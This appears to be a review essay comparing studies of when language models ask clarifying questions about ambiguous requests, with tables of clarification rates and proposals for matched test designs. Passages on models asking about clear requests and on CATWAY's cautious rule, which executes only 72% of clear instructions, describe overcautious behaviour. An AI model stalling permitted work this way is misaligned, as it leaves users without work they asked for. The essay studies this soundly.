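People who type an ambiguous question usually don't leave an obvious gap like "this chief". Su and Cardie tested ten models on 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The dataset's labels depend on which readings the annotators thought of. Without retrieved passages, the models asked for clarification on an average of 1.2% of the ambiguous questions.

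The two groups aren't matched, but Su and Cardie also report how often the models asked for clarification when given the rewrites of the ambiguous questions. The pair difference in the table compares the ambiguous questions with these rewrites, which serve as the clear versions.

| Model | Retrieved passages | Ambiguous | Rewrites | Pair difference | Unambiguous (unmatched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
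| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 4.9% | 5.3% | −0.4 | 5.4% |
| | Yes | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| | Yes | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| | Yes | 1.0% | 1.1% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| The other seven | No | 0.2–0.7% | 0.0–0.2% | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0–0.2% |
| | Yes | 0.0–0.3% | 0.0–0.1% | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked about as often whether or not the question was ambiguous, which is consistent with a fixed rate of asking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less than half as often as Haiku about ambiguous questions, but it showed the clearest difference between ambiguous questions and their rewrites. It asked about roughly 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions and 12 of the 2,460 rewrites. The counts for the other models are too small to support much of a conclusion. GPT-4.1, for example,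 asked about only two ambiguous questions.

If the published rate for clear rewrites pools all of them, a question with many readings counts more toward that rate than toward the rate for ambiguous questions, because it has more rewrites. Averaging over each question's rewrites first would fix this.

Retrieved passages reduced how often models asked for clarification on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 5.4% to 0.5% on unambiguous questions and from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous ones. The passages seem to have helped the model ask mainly when a question was ambiguous.

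On the matched rewrites, however, Haiku's rate fell from 5.3% to 2.0%, close to the drop on the ambiguous questions. This suggests that most of the apparent improvement came from comparing questions about different subjects. The rewrites may slightly overstate this, because some of them probably couldn't be answered from their passages. Haiku refused to answer 4.4% of the rewrites without passages and 9.3% with them, and it may have asked about some others for the same reason.

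Su and Cardie's main finding is that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it, and matching also weakens the claim that they recognise it. When asked to judge the questions, GPT-4.1 called 75.5% of the ambiguous ones ambiguous, but also 52.2% of the clear rewrites. That gap of about 23 points was the largest of any model, and the smallest was about 7. The models could therefore partly distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, but much less well than their rates on ambiguous questions alone suggest.

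These small clarification rates also depend on a judge model, GPT-5 nano, whose labels are inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. Those labels imply that at least 99.2% of the replies gave an answer with no question or refusal, but the judge put only 91.7% in that category. This gap is larger than any clarification rate in the study. It may not affect the labels for clarifying questions, but a human check of them would have been worthwhile.

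The models are also old by now, though it is unclear which Claude versions produced the rates above. Su and Cardie call them 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, but a table in their appendix lists identifiers for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which date from autumn 2025.

### Why one study found 34% and the other about 1%

Differences in scoring can't explain the gap, and they probably make it look smaller than it is. Su and Cardie counted a clarifying question even when the reply also gave an answer, while Sadi and colleagues counted only replies without a candidate answer. Sadi and colleagues also counted refusals, but adding refusals to Su and Cardie's figures wouldn't raise any model's rate on ambiguous questions much above 5%.

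An obvious reason is that the ambiguity in these questions is easier to spot than the ambiguity in AmbigQA. A reader needs no knowledge of chiefs to see that "this chief" refers to nobody in particular. Kuhn and colleagues wrote their own pairs partly because the AmbigQA paper describes the dataset's ambiguity as "sometimes subtle" and often apparent only after reading Wikipedia.

A model may also need to know more than one answer to such a question to recognize the ambiguity. Tang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.5, on how many of the valid answers to AmbigQA questions they could give when each reading was spelled out. Larger models could give more, but even the best fell well short of giving all of them.

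Some questions that AmbigQA labels ambiguous don't need clarification. When Tang and colleagues checked the dataset by hand, they found that "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" counted as ambiguous only because its rewrites added different years. As worded, the question has one answer. They also found that AmbigQA had split "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" into its two parts, although a single reply could cover both. A model is right to answer these questions directly, but doing so lowers its clarification rate.

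But not every model asks when a detail is obviously missing. Kuhn and colleagues edited questions in much the same way as Sadi and colleagues, and both studies took many of their questions from TriviaQA, but Kuhn and colleagues' model, text-davinci-002, almost never asked. The most likely reason is that developers have since trained models on more conversations in which the assistant asks for missing information. Kuhn and colleagues suspected that their model had seen few such conversations. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the training data, and the two studies also used different prompts.

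Prompts may also account for some of the gap between the two newer studies. Su and Cardie told models to answer the question directly, which may discourage asking more than a request for accuracy and concision does, but they don't give the exact wording. They also report a run with a "refuse if ambiguous" setting, in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o answered about as many ambiguous questions correctly as before. The setting therefore can't have made them refuse many questions they would otherwise have got right. This suggests a small change of prompt would not have raised the rate to 34%, at least for those two models.

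The type of question and the age of the models are therefore the most likely causes, but how much each contributes is unknown because no model appears in both studies. Running Sadi and colleagues' five models on the AmbigQA questions and their rewrites, with the same prompt and scoring as before, would separate the two causes. If the models asked for clarification on about a third of the ambiguous questions too, the age of Su and Cardie's models would be the better explanation. If they asked on only about 1%, the 34% rate would be specific to questions with a conspicuous gap.

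## Does the difference remain when wording is matched or identical?

When Sadi and colleagues removed a name from a question, they also made the question shorter and stranger, so the wording could explain part of their 32-point difference. Closer matching reduces this problem, and the closest possible match keeps the request word for word and changes only the situation around it.

### Fifty matched questions about pictures

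*RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) tested models that can read images. Its main set pairs each of 500 questions, such as "What color is the bus?", with a photograph of several things of the kind named. The set avoids photographs in which one candidate stands out, and the largest is generally at most 50% bigger than the next.

They sorted the replies into three classes. An *explicit* reply asks which bus the user means, points out the ambiguity or describes several buses. An *implicit* reply describes one bus and identifies it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue". A *high-risk* reply says only "The bus is red".

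GPT-4o gave explicit replies most often (43.3%), but in their explicit replies the models always described several things and never asked a clarifying question. The researchers then added "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" to each question. With this addition, GPT-4o and LLaVA-34B gave explicit replies more often and Molmo 7B-D gave them less often. Almost all the explicit replies still described several things.

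To check whether the added sentence also caused needless questions, Testoni and colleagues took 50 of the ambiguous questions and wrote an unambiguous counterpart for each, about the same picture and with similar length and structure. They ran these counterparts on the same three models. They report no rates for the counterparts, only that the models did not ask needless questions or describe several things under either prompt.

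| Type of reply | 500 ambiguous questions | 50 clear counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question, original prompt | None | None |
| Clarifying question, added sentence | Very few | None |
| Several things described, original prompt | 43.3% for GPT-4o, less for the others | None |
| Several things described, added sentence | More for GPT-4o and LLaVA-34B, less for Molmo 7B-D | None |

The models hardly asked clarifying questions about either version, so the pair difference for these questions is close to zero, and it is unsurprising that the models asked no needless ones. The difference is large for responses that describe several things, at least for GPT-4o, and a habit of describing everything in the picture can't explain it.

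Testoni and colleagues conclude that the added sentence helped models recognise ambiguity. The check rules out that the sentence makes models list things whatever the question. But it used only 50 questions, and a model that gave needless replies to 6% of clear questions would still give none in a sample that size about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). The three models also date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

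The wording also differs, because the picture stays the same and the clear question has to name a different object or specify which bus. The choice of noun may affect the replies. GPT-4o and Molmo gave mostly explicit replies to ambiguous questions about a "person", but about half as many when the question used a word such as "woman" or "kid". These questions came with different pictures, so the noun may not be the cause.

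Another of their experiments shows a wording effect more directly. They generated 45 pictures of two people and asked "What is the person wearing?" GPT-4o and Molmo gave explicit replies in all but one case. The researchers then added an adjective to the question that can't be judged from the picture, such as "assertive" or "rational". Explicit replies became rarer than they had been even on the photographs. The models usually described whoever fitted the stereotype, with little sign that they recognized there were two people to choose from.

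People did much better on the photographs. Four volunteers each answered 25 ambiguous questions and 25 clear ones about the same pictures. Of their 100 replies to the ambiguous questions, 91 addressed the ambiguity explicitly, about half by asking a clarifying question and half by describing several things. They answered every clear question correctly, so their pair difference for clarifying questions was about 45 points. The instructions may have encouraged questions, however, by warning that some items might be hard to understand without context.

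### A thousand pairs of kitchen instructions

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot. Both instructions in a pair come with the same written list of the kitchen's contents. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", and the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one.

That pair differs by one word, but the clear versions average 26.2 words and the ambiguous ones 21.2, so length is still a cue. In another pair, "Fill the glass food storage container with honey for convenient storage" becomes "Fill the food storage container with honey". Removing "glass" creates the ambiguity, but the edit also removes "for convenient storage", which is unrelated to the ambiguity.

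Ivanova and colleagues divide the ambiguous versions by what someone would need to know to resolve them:

- *Preferences* (42% of pairs): only the user can say, as with the two mugs, so the robot should ask.
- *Common sense knowledge* (42.5%): most people would know, for example that a toaster is the thing to toast bread with.
- *Safety* (15.5%): kitchen safety settles the matter, for example which plate can go in the microwave.

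The robot should rarely ask about the common-sense and safety instructions, because most of them have only one reasonable reading and so are clear by the definition of real ambiguity used here. They are useful controls because they leave out a detail, just as the preference instructions do. A model that reacts to vague wording should ask about all three types, while one that weighs the possible readings should ask mainly about preferences.

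The published scores hardly test whether the difference remains when wording is matched or identical, because most of the methods never produce a question. In KnowNo, for example, a language model proposes several next actions for a robot and gives each a probability. The method keeps every action whose probability passes a threshold, which the researchers set using 100 sample tasks so that the right action should be kept about 80% of the time. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise, with two or more left, the method counts as asking for help.

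LAP works similarly but also considers whether each action is feasible. LofreeCP relies on how often the model proposes each action when sampled repeatedly. In the two simpler methods, the model either labels its own choice as certain or uncertain (Binary) or never asks for help (No Help). The table gives the help rate for each combination of method and model that ever asked. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

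| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, Llama 2 | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama 3 | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 26% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |

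On preference instructions, where the robot should always ask, the rate of asking was between 10 points lower and 2 points higher than on clear instructions. This comparison isn't strictly paired, since the clear column seems to include the clear versions of all three types. But averaging the other three columns, weighted by their share of the dataset, gives a similar result. For LofreeCP with GPT-3.5, that average is 31%, against 34% for the clear versions.

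Ivanova and colleagues also report how often a method keeps more actions for the ambiguous version of a pair than for the clear one. They write that only LofreeCP reaches 10% on this measure, but their table gives KnowNo 27% with GPT-3.5 and 40% with Llama 3. The 27% is inconsistent with KnowNo's help rate of zero with GPT-3.5, which means it never kept more than one action. The measure excludes pairs where the method kept no actions for the clear version, so a pair can count only if it kept at least two for the ambiguous version.

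Even if the 40% figure were correct, it would be hard to interpret because the measure, like paired accuracy, does not account for pairs that change in the opposite direction. Llama 3's nearly equal help rates suggest that many pairs changed that way.

AmbiK's results are therefore evidence against these methods as tested with models from 2023 and 2024, but only weak evidence about whether a model would ask the user a question if it could simply write one.

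### Instructions that are faulty but not ambiguous

A model might notice that something is wrong with an instruction without recognizing that the instruction has two readings. It would still ask about ambiguous instructions and act on clear ones, so comparing the two versions could not reveal the problem. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds two kinds of instruction that could reveal it. Infeasible instructions need an object, place or ability that is unavailable to the robot, and unsafe instructions break a safety rule or come from someone with no right to give them. The robot should refuse both.

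| Explanation | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the possible readings | Acts | Asks | Refuses | Refuses |
| Notices only that something is wrong | Acts | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Derner wrote 25 sets of four instructions for a factory robot and 25 for an indoor delivery robot, with drafting help from the language model Claude Opus 5.5. Each set contains clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe versions of one task. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the factory stocks three types of bolt. In a blind check, Derner chose the intended response for 197 of the 200 instructions.

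In November 2026, he tested small models from three families (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. When asked to label each instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, the models were right 93.4% to 99.4% of the time on these sets. A model that could only tell clear instructions from faulty ones, and guessed the type of fault, would be right about 49% of the time. So these models can tell ambiguity from other faults, at least when asked to choose a label.

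Su and Cardie's experiments showed that labelling an instruction as ambiguous is different from asking about it. Derner also had the models choose between executing, asking and refusing. On a separate set of household instructions, the models executed 92% of the clear ones, so their false-ask rate was at most 8%. They asked about 23% of the whole set.

The 23% figure pools all four kinds of instruction, so it can't distinguish the two explanations in the table, which differ only in how often the model asks about each kind. It is close to the 20% of instructions that were ambiguous, but a model that asked about half of the ambiguous instructions and many of the infeasible ones could produce the same figure.

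A question about an infeasible instruction isn't always a mistake, either. If the user wants strawberry yogurt and there is only vanilla, "Would vanilla do?" is a helpful reply. The direct prompt allowed only the word "ask", so nobody can tell whether a model would have asked that or which yogurt the user wanted.

The instructions are also less closely matched than the fourfold design suggests. An infeasible version has to mention something the robot lacks and an unsafe one has to break a rule, so the four instructions can't have the same wording. The household set is matched even more loosely, because it has 171 clear and ambiguous pairs from AmbiK but another 190 clear instructions with no ambiguous partner. Its unsafe instructions come from two other collections, and Derner alone wrote the infeasible ones with AI help. A model could partly tell the kinds of instruction apart by their style,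 much as Kamiński and colleagues' word-count classifier did.

Derner filtered the AmbiK pairs more strictly than in the original dataset, leaving out those where the choice was between interchangeable tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. The two mugs would probably be excluded under this rule. Even after filtering, he agreed in a blind check with the intended response for only 34 of 40 clear versions and 36 of 40 ambiguous ones. If every disagreement marks a wrong label, a flawless model would have a pair difference of about 75 percentage points on this sample (1 − 0.15 − 0.10).

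CATWAY is a rule that selects the response in place of the model. It combines ten sampled labels with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk to estimate the probability that an instruction is of each kind, then selects the response with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the instruction is clear with probability *p* and otherwise ambiguous, the expected penalty is 5(1 − *p*) for executing and *p* for asking, so the rule selects execution only when *p* is above 5/6.

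This caution reduced the average penalty on the household instructions from 0.83 to 0.28, but the rule executed only 72% of the clear ones. Such behaviour may reveal little about the model, as a simpler rule that used only the ten labels shows. On the new factory and delivery instructions, Gemma without reasoning labelled 42 instructions "clear" in all ten samples, and all 42 were clear. The simpler rule still asked about every one of them. One of its settings, fitted on household data, was 0.447, just above the limit of 0.417 beyond which the rule asks even when the labels are unanimous. At 0.398, the next lower value Derner tried, it would have executed all 42 with the same labels.

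### One cabinet, two or three

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) kept the request identical in experiments with people. Participants imagined being in a small kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, where a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" As with the two Annas, wording can't explain any difference between the versions.

The researchers excluded two of the experiment's 120 participants for failing attention checks. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take actions such as opening a particular cabinet or asking which cabinet the pots are in. Other scenarios did not specify how to do something or by when. The scenarios also varied in how serious a mistake would be, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

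| Change in the situation | Rating of the clarifying question | Rating of acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| From one option to two | +19.9 (14.8 to 24.9) | −25.9 (−30.4 to −21.3) |
| From two options to three | 0.0 (−5.0 to 5.2) | −7.9 (−11.4 to −4.4) |
| From a cheap mistake to a costly one | +4.5 (0.4 to 8.5) | −6.6 (−9.7 to −3.5) |

The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true effect under the statistical model. Adding a second option made people about 20 points more inclined to ask, and adding a third made no further difference. Analyses by scenario type suggest that the effect came mainly from cases like the cabinets, where it was unclear which thing the speaker meant. The effect was weaker, and not quite credible, when the manner or the deadline was unclear.

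The fall in direct action is harder to interpret. A person who is sure to open a cabinet can give that action a high rating when there is only one, but may divide the rating between left and right when there are two. The average rating for acting directly would then fall even if nobody became more hesitant.

Participants could also choose "Why should I do that?", a question that would not clarify the request. If uncertainty simply made people more inquisitive, this question's rating should have risen too. Going from one option to two raised the clarifying question's rating by 22.7 points (15.8 to 29.5) more than it raised the rating of "Why should I do that?"

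This control is worth copying in a test of language models, but its question, "Why should I do that?", is a rude reply to a friend, and people rated it low throughout. A question such as "How big a pot do you need?" would be a harder test, because it is reasonable however many cabinets there are. The clarifying question, "Which cabinet are the pots in?", was bound to get a low rating in a kitchen with one cabinet, because it makes little sense there.

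The ratings also measure what people think they would do when offered a question as an option, not how often they would come up with the question themselves.

### When is a question worth asking?

In another experiment, with 125 participants, Tsvilodub and colleagues again kept the request the same. A customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar has either four drinks or eight, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer is either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. Participants chose whether to list everything, list only one kind or ask what the customer wanted.

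With eight drinks, people asked more often when the customer's preference was uncertain. With four, uncertainty made no credible difference to how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list all the drinks. People seem to ask when they are both unsure and would find it tedious to list every option.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with *expected regret*, the amount a person can expect to lose by acting now instead of first learning what the other person wants. Suppose an answer that suits the customer is worth 1, and one that covers only the wrong kind of drink is worth 0. A full list always includes the right drinks but costs some effort, δ, so it is worth 1 − δ. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind. Listing only the likelier kind has an expected regret of ε, and listing everything has a regret of δ. A sensible person takes the better of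 the two, so

expected regret = min(ε, δ).

The probability of asking rises with this regret:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(regret − *c*))),

where *c* is the regret at which asking has a 50% chance and τ sets how steeply the probability rises. The researchers fitted all the values to the participants' choices, which gave τ = 3.60 and *c* = 0.18. With eight drinks and an uncertain preference, ε is 0.49 and δ is 0.32. The regret is therefore 0.32, and the probability of asking is

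1 / (1 + e^(−3.60 × 0.14)) ≈ 62%.

The same calculation for all four situations gives:

| Situation | ε | δ | Expected regret | P(ask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, preference uncertain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, preference uncertain | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

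Uncertainty raises the probability of asking by 13 percentage points when there are eight drinks but not when there are four, because listing four drinks is the better choice with or without uncertainty. Models that left out either the cost term or the uncertainty fitted the participants' choices worse. The full model still missed some patterns, such as a tendency to pick whichever kind of drink the story mentioned last.

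The formula shouldn't be applied to clear requests, because it still gives a 34% chance of asking when there is nothing to regret. That is far too high when, for example, a kitchen has only one cabinet. The drinks experiment had no condition without uncertainty, so its data could not correct this. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave an extension to physical actions for later, partly because the effort of a long answer is hard to compare with the damage from breaking down the wrong door.

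Expected regret could explain some of GPT-4o's answers to the picture questions. Saying that one bus is blue and the other two are red takes little effort and answers the question under every reading. GPT-4o may have listed several buses for the same reason that people listed four drinks, in which case its lack of clarifying questions doesn't show that it missed the ambiguity. This explanation doesn't cover the replies that described only one bus. A fairer test of asking would use requests that the model can't satisfy under every reading at once, such as a request to send a confidential draft to Anna when the user knows two people with that name.

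### People who act first

In real tasks, people often don't ask for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* examined 100 dialogues from a Minecraft game in which one player, the architect, tells another, the builder, what to build. Annotators had marked 16 places where a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the game world. The human builders didn't ask a relevant question at any of them. They did ask when an instruction left out a property they needed, for example, "what color blocks?"

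The researchers gave several language models the conversation up to each of these places. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question for 5 of the ambiguous phrases, DeepSeek-R1 8B for 3 and Llama 2 13B for none. Giving Llama 2 a worked example of reasoning raised its count to 3.

These results don't show that Llama 3.3 notices such ambiguity better than people do. Its instructions required a question if anything was potentially unclear, and the required reply format had a field for one. It asked 383 questions in total. The study lists 440 places where a question might be expected, so if each was tested once, the model asked about 87% of the time. Because there were no matched clear versions, the 5 relevant questions could come from a model that asks about nearly everything and sometimes happens to ask something relevant.

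The human builders' silence doesn't mean they missed the ambiguity, either. A misplaced block is easy to move, and the architect will soon point it out, so the expected regret of guessing is low. The imagined kitchen also differs because the question was already on the list of options. Nobody has tested which difference matters more, but the contrast suggests that how often people ask shouldn't be a fixed standard for models.

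### The same request for a model

Few experiments seem to give language models an identical request in both an ambiguous and a clear situation. RACQUET, AmbiK, CATWAY and the block-and-bowl pairs all change the request. Ellinger and Groh's "Why can it fly?" questions come close to keeping it identical.

The models in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* held back no more often when an instruction could refer to more pieces. This doesn't necessarily mean they are insensitive to real ambiguity, since people's ratings didn't change between two cabinets and three either. The informative comparison is between one possible referent and two.

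AmbiK could supply a much larger test with little extra work. Suppose the kitchen contains vanilla and Greek yogurt, and the user says "Add honey to the yogurt". Replacing the Greek yogurt with cream cheese makes the same request clear and keeps the number of items the same. Using both kitchens with AmbiK's usual change of wording gives four prompts:

| Request | Vanilla and Greek yogurt | Vanilla yogurt and cream cheese |
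|---|---|---|
| "Add honey to the yogurt" | Ambiguous | Clear |
| "Add honey to the vanilla yogurt" | Clear | Clear |

A model that asks whenever the request omits the flavour would ask about both prompts in the top row. A model that asks whenever the kitchen holds two similar things would ask about both in the left column. Only a model that combines the request with the kitchen's contents would ask about the ambiguous prompt alone. The interaction between request and kitchen measures whether a model combines them, and it is zero for both shortcuts.

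The test could also include an infeasible instruction that differs from the clear one by a single word, such as "Add honey to the strawberry yogurt." Derner's 171 AmbiK pairs already include the ambiguous and clear wordings, along with a kitchen containing at least two objects the ambiguous wording could refer to, so an experimenter would mainly need to write a second kitchen for each pair.

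## Could difficulty or a general readiness to ask explain the result?

Because the request is the same in both kitchens, its wording can't explain why a model asks more often in one than in the other, but its difficulty could. A robot that guesses which yogurt the user wants will often be wrong when there are two and almost never when there is one. A model that asks whenever it expects to fail would therefore ask more often when there are two, without comparing the possible meanings of the request. It would also ask about requests that are clear but hard, so a test can detect such a model by including them.

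A general readiness to ask can't create a pair difference by itself, but a model that almost never asks, or almost always does, will have a pair difference near zero even if it recognises ambiguity well.

### Colour grids that are hard to tell apart

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) compared asking with difficulty in a game where one player describes an object and the other has to pick it out. The descriptions came from earlier games between people. In each round, the speaker saw three grids of nine coloured squares and described one, the target, for example as "Bottom left is bright pink". The other two grids had very different colours from the target in "far" rounds and similar colours in "close" rounds, with "split" rounds in between.

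Three models that can read images played the listener twice. In the baseline, they had to pick a grid, and Ali and colleagues took the majority of five answers. In the second run, the prompt required them to ask a question if they were uncertain. The first two rows of the table cover 481 rounds, and the others cover all 11,820.

| Model | Rounds where it asked | Baseline accuracy, all rounds | Baseline accuracy, rounds where it asked |
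|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24% | 77% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, full set | 24% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full set | under 0.1% | 52% | 20% |

(The rate for Qwen-7B is the one in Ali and colleagues' text. Their detailed results give 0.2%.)

GPT-5-mini tended to ask in rounds it found hard. Judging by the figures, it asked in about 42% of the rounds it got wrong in the baseline, but in only 10% of those it got right. If someone had labelled the first group "ambiguous" and the second "clear", this would look like a large pair difference.

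The questions may still have been responses to ambiguity, because similar colours make a description both harder to apply and more likely to fit two grids. GPT-5-mini asked in 6% of far rounds, 17% of split rounds and 17% of close rounds, which either difficulty or ambiguity could explain. In one round the speaker called a square grey, and the model replied that no square in that position looked plainly grey. Nobody labelled the descriptions as ambiguous or clear, so the data can't separate the two explanations. The human listeners picked the right grid in 94% of the rounds, so most descriptions were probably good enough to identify it.

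Qwen-72B asked about equally often at every level of difficulty. One of the researchers judged only 42% of its 116 questions relevant to the task. Many of the others were generic, such as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" She answered the relevant questions and reworded the description in reply to the rest, but the model's accuracy on those rounds fell slightly, from 78% to 74%. A general readiness to ask describes this model better than an ability to notice ambiguity, though on the full set it asked somewhat more in rounds that were hard for it.

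Ali and colleagues also report a "relaxed" accuracy that counts any question as a success. Qwen-72B's accuracy rises from 77% to 80% on this measure, which they take as a sign that the model asked in rounds it would otherwise have got wrong. But a model that asked in a random 24% of rounds and kept its baseline accuracy in the rest would score about 83% (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.77), so the rise is not evidence that Qwen-72B chose well when to ask.

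### Unsure of the meaning or unsure of the answer

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether common uncertainty measures can separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer, a distinction drawn by Cole and colleagues. They calculated six measures for models' answers to AmbigQA questions. Some are based on the probability the model assigns to its answer, and others on how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning.

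For Llama 3.1 8B, all six barely separated ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55 (0.5 is guessing). Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73, but the two groups of questions are unmatched, so the classifiers may have learned differences in subject or wording.

The study did not measure asking, but its result limits what uncertainty alone could explain. Suppose a model asked for clarification whenever its uncertainty was above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. With an AUROC of 0.54, and assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread, it would do so for roughly 53% of the ambiguous questions and 47% of the others. Uncertainty of this kind could hardly produce a large difference in how often a model asks on AmbigQA.

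Ambiguous questions were also slightly harder. Llama answered 60% of them correctly, compared with 63% of the unambiguous ones, and the figures for Qwen3 14B were 50% and 55%. Even this small gap is notable, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues accepted any valid answer, which should have made the ambiguous questions easier.

Difficulty could matter more when an experimenter deletes a detail from a question. When Sadi and colleagues did this, the models they tested made more errors. But there is reason to doubt that predicted failure caused most of the requests for the missing name. The models got 39% of the full questions wrong, yet they attempted more than 98% of them. If they asked whenever they predicted that they would fail, they must not have predicted most of these errors.

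Difficulty or a general readiness to ask could explain the result, because models are often overconfident. In the reference game, Qwen-7B chose the right grid in about half the rounds, but on average 87% of its five answers agreed with one another. Error rates alone therefore can't rule out difficulty, so the test needs a control.

### Two ways to control for difficulty

One control is to keep only the pairs for which the model can answer every reading of the question. The experimenter spells out each reading, asks the model each one several times, and drops the pair unless the model is nearly always right. For "Who won the US Open in 2023?", the model would have to know both the men's and the women's singles champion. If it does and still asks "Which event?", it can't be asking because it doesn't know the answer.

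This may discard many pairs, since even the best model Tang and colleagues tested fell well short of giving every valid answer to AmbigQA questions. The remaining pairs will mostly concern famous things and will differ between models, so researchers should compare models only on the pairs that all of them pass, and report how many pairs they dropped.

A model might also know both answers but expect to fail. The second control therefore adds a version that is hard but clear.

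| Version | Example | A model that compares readings | A model that asks when it expects to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Who won the US Open in 2023?" | Asks | Asks |
| Clear and easy | "Who won the men's singles at the US Open in 2023?" | Answers | Answers |
| Clear and hard | "Who won the boys' doubles at the US Open in 1996?" | Answers or admits it doesn't know | Asks |

Suppose a model asks a clarifying question on 60% of the ambiguous versions, 5% of the easy clear ones and 15% of the hard clear ones. The ambiguous and easy clear versions differ by 55 points, but difficulty could account for 10 of those, leaving 45 that it doesn't explain. This subtraction is fair only if the hard clear version is as hard for the model as the ambiguous one. The experimenter can check this by making the model answer both and comparing its accuracy, counting an answer to the ambiguous version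 as right only if it fits the reading a simulated user intended.

Scoring matters more here than in an ordinary pair, because "I don't know" is a good reply to the hard version. If the experimenter counts refusals together with clarifying questions, as Sadi and colleagues did, an honest model will seem to ask clarifying questions because the request is difficult.

In the reference game, all three versions could use the same description. "The grid with seven pink squares" is clear and easy if the other grids have one and two pink squares. It is clear but harder if they have six and eight, because the model has to count carefully. If a second grid also has seven, the description is ambiguous. No published experiment on clarifying questions seems to have compared three versions in this way.

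### When questions cost points

Instructions, prices and training can all change how ready a model is to ask. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of a price on asking in a game where models build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions omit a colour or a number. In one, the builder has to stack three green blocks and then "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one". Most readers would assume the yellow stack should also have three blocks.

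Two simulated speakers take turns giving 20 instructions each, 12 of them underspecified. "Pragmatic Pia" omits a detail only when the natural assumption is correct. "Literal Lisa" omits details carelessly, and the natural assumption is correct for only 4 of her 12 underspecified instructions. After each attempt, the builder sees the intended structure, so it can learn how far to trust each speaker.

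This is close to a minimal pair with identical wording. Once a builder knows Pia, her incomplete instructions have one reasonable reading, while the same kind of instruction from Lisa remains ambiguous.

In a pilot with no penalty for asking questions, models asked about almost every underspecified instruction. Bila and colleagues point out that this could reflect uncertainty or just a habit of asking. They therefore gave models +10 points for a correct structure, −10 for a wrong one and −5 for a question, with at most one question per instruction.

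If *p* is the probability that the natural assumption is correct, relying on it earns an average of

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points.

Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking raises the expected score only when *p* is below 0.75. *p* is 1 for Pia and one third for Lisa. A builder that had learned this would never ask Pia about an omitted detail and would always ask Lisa. The table gives the average number of questions to each speaker, and the last row shows the averages for this ideal builder.

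| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |
| Ideal builder | 0 | 12 | 100% |

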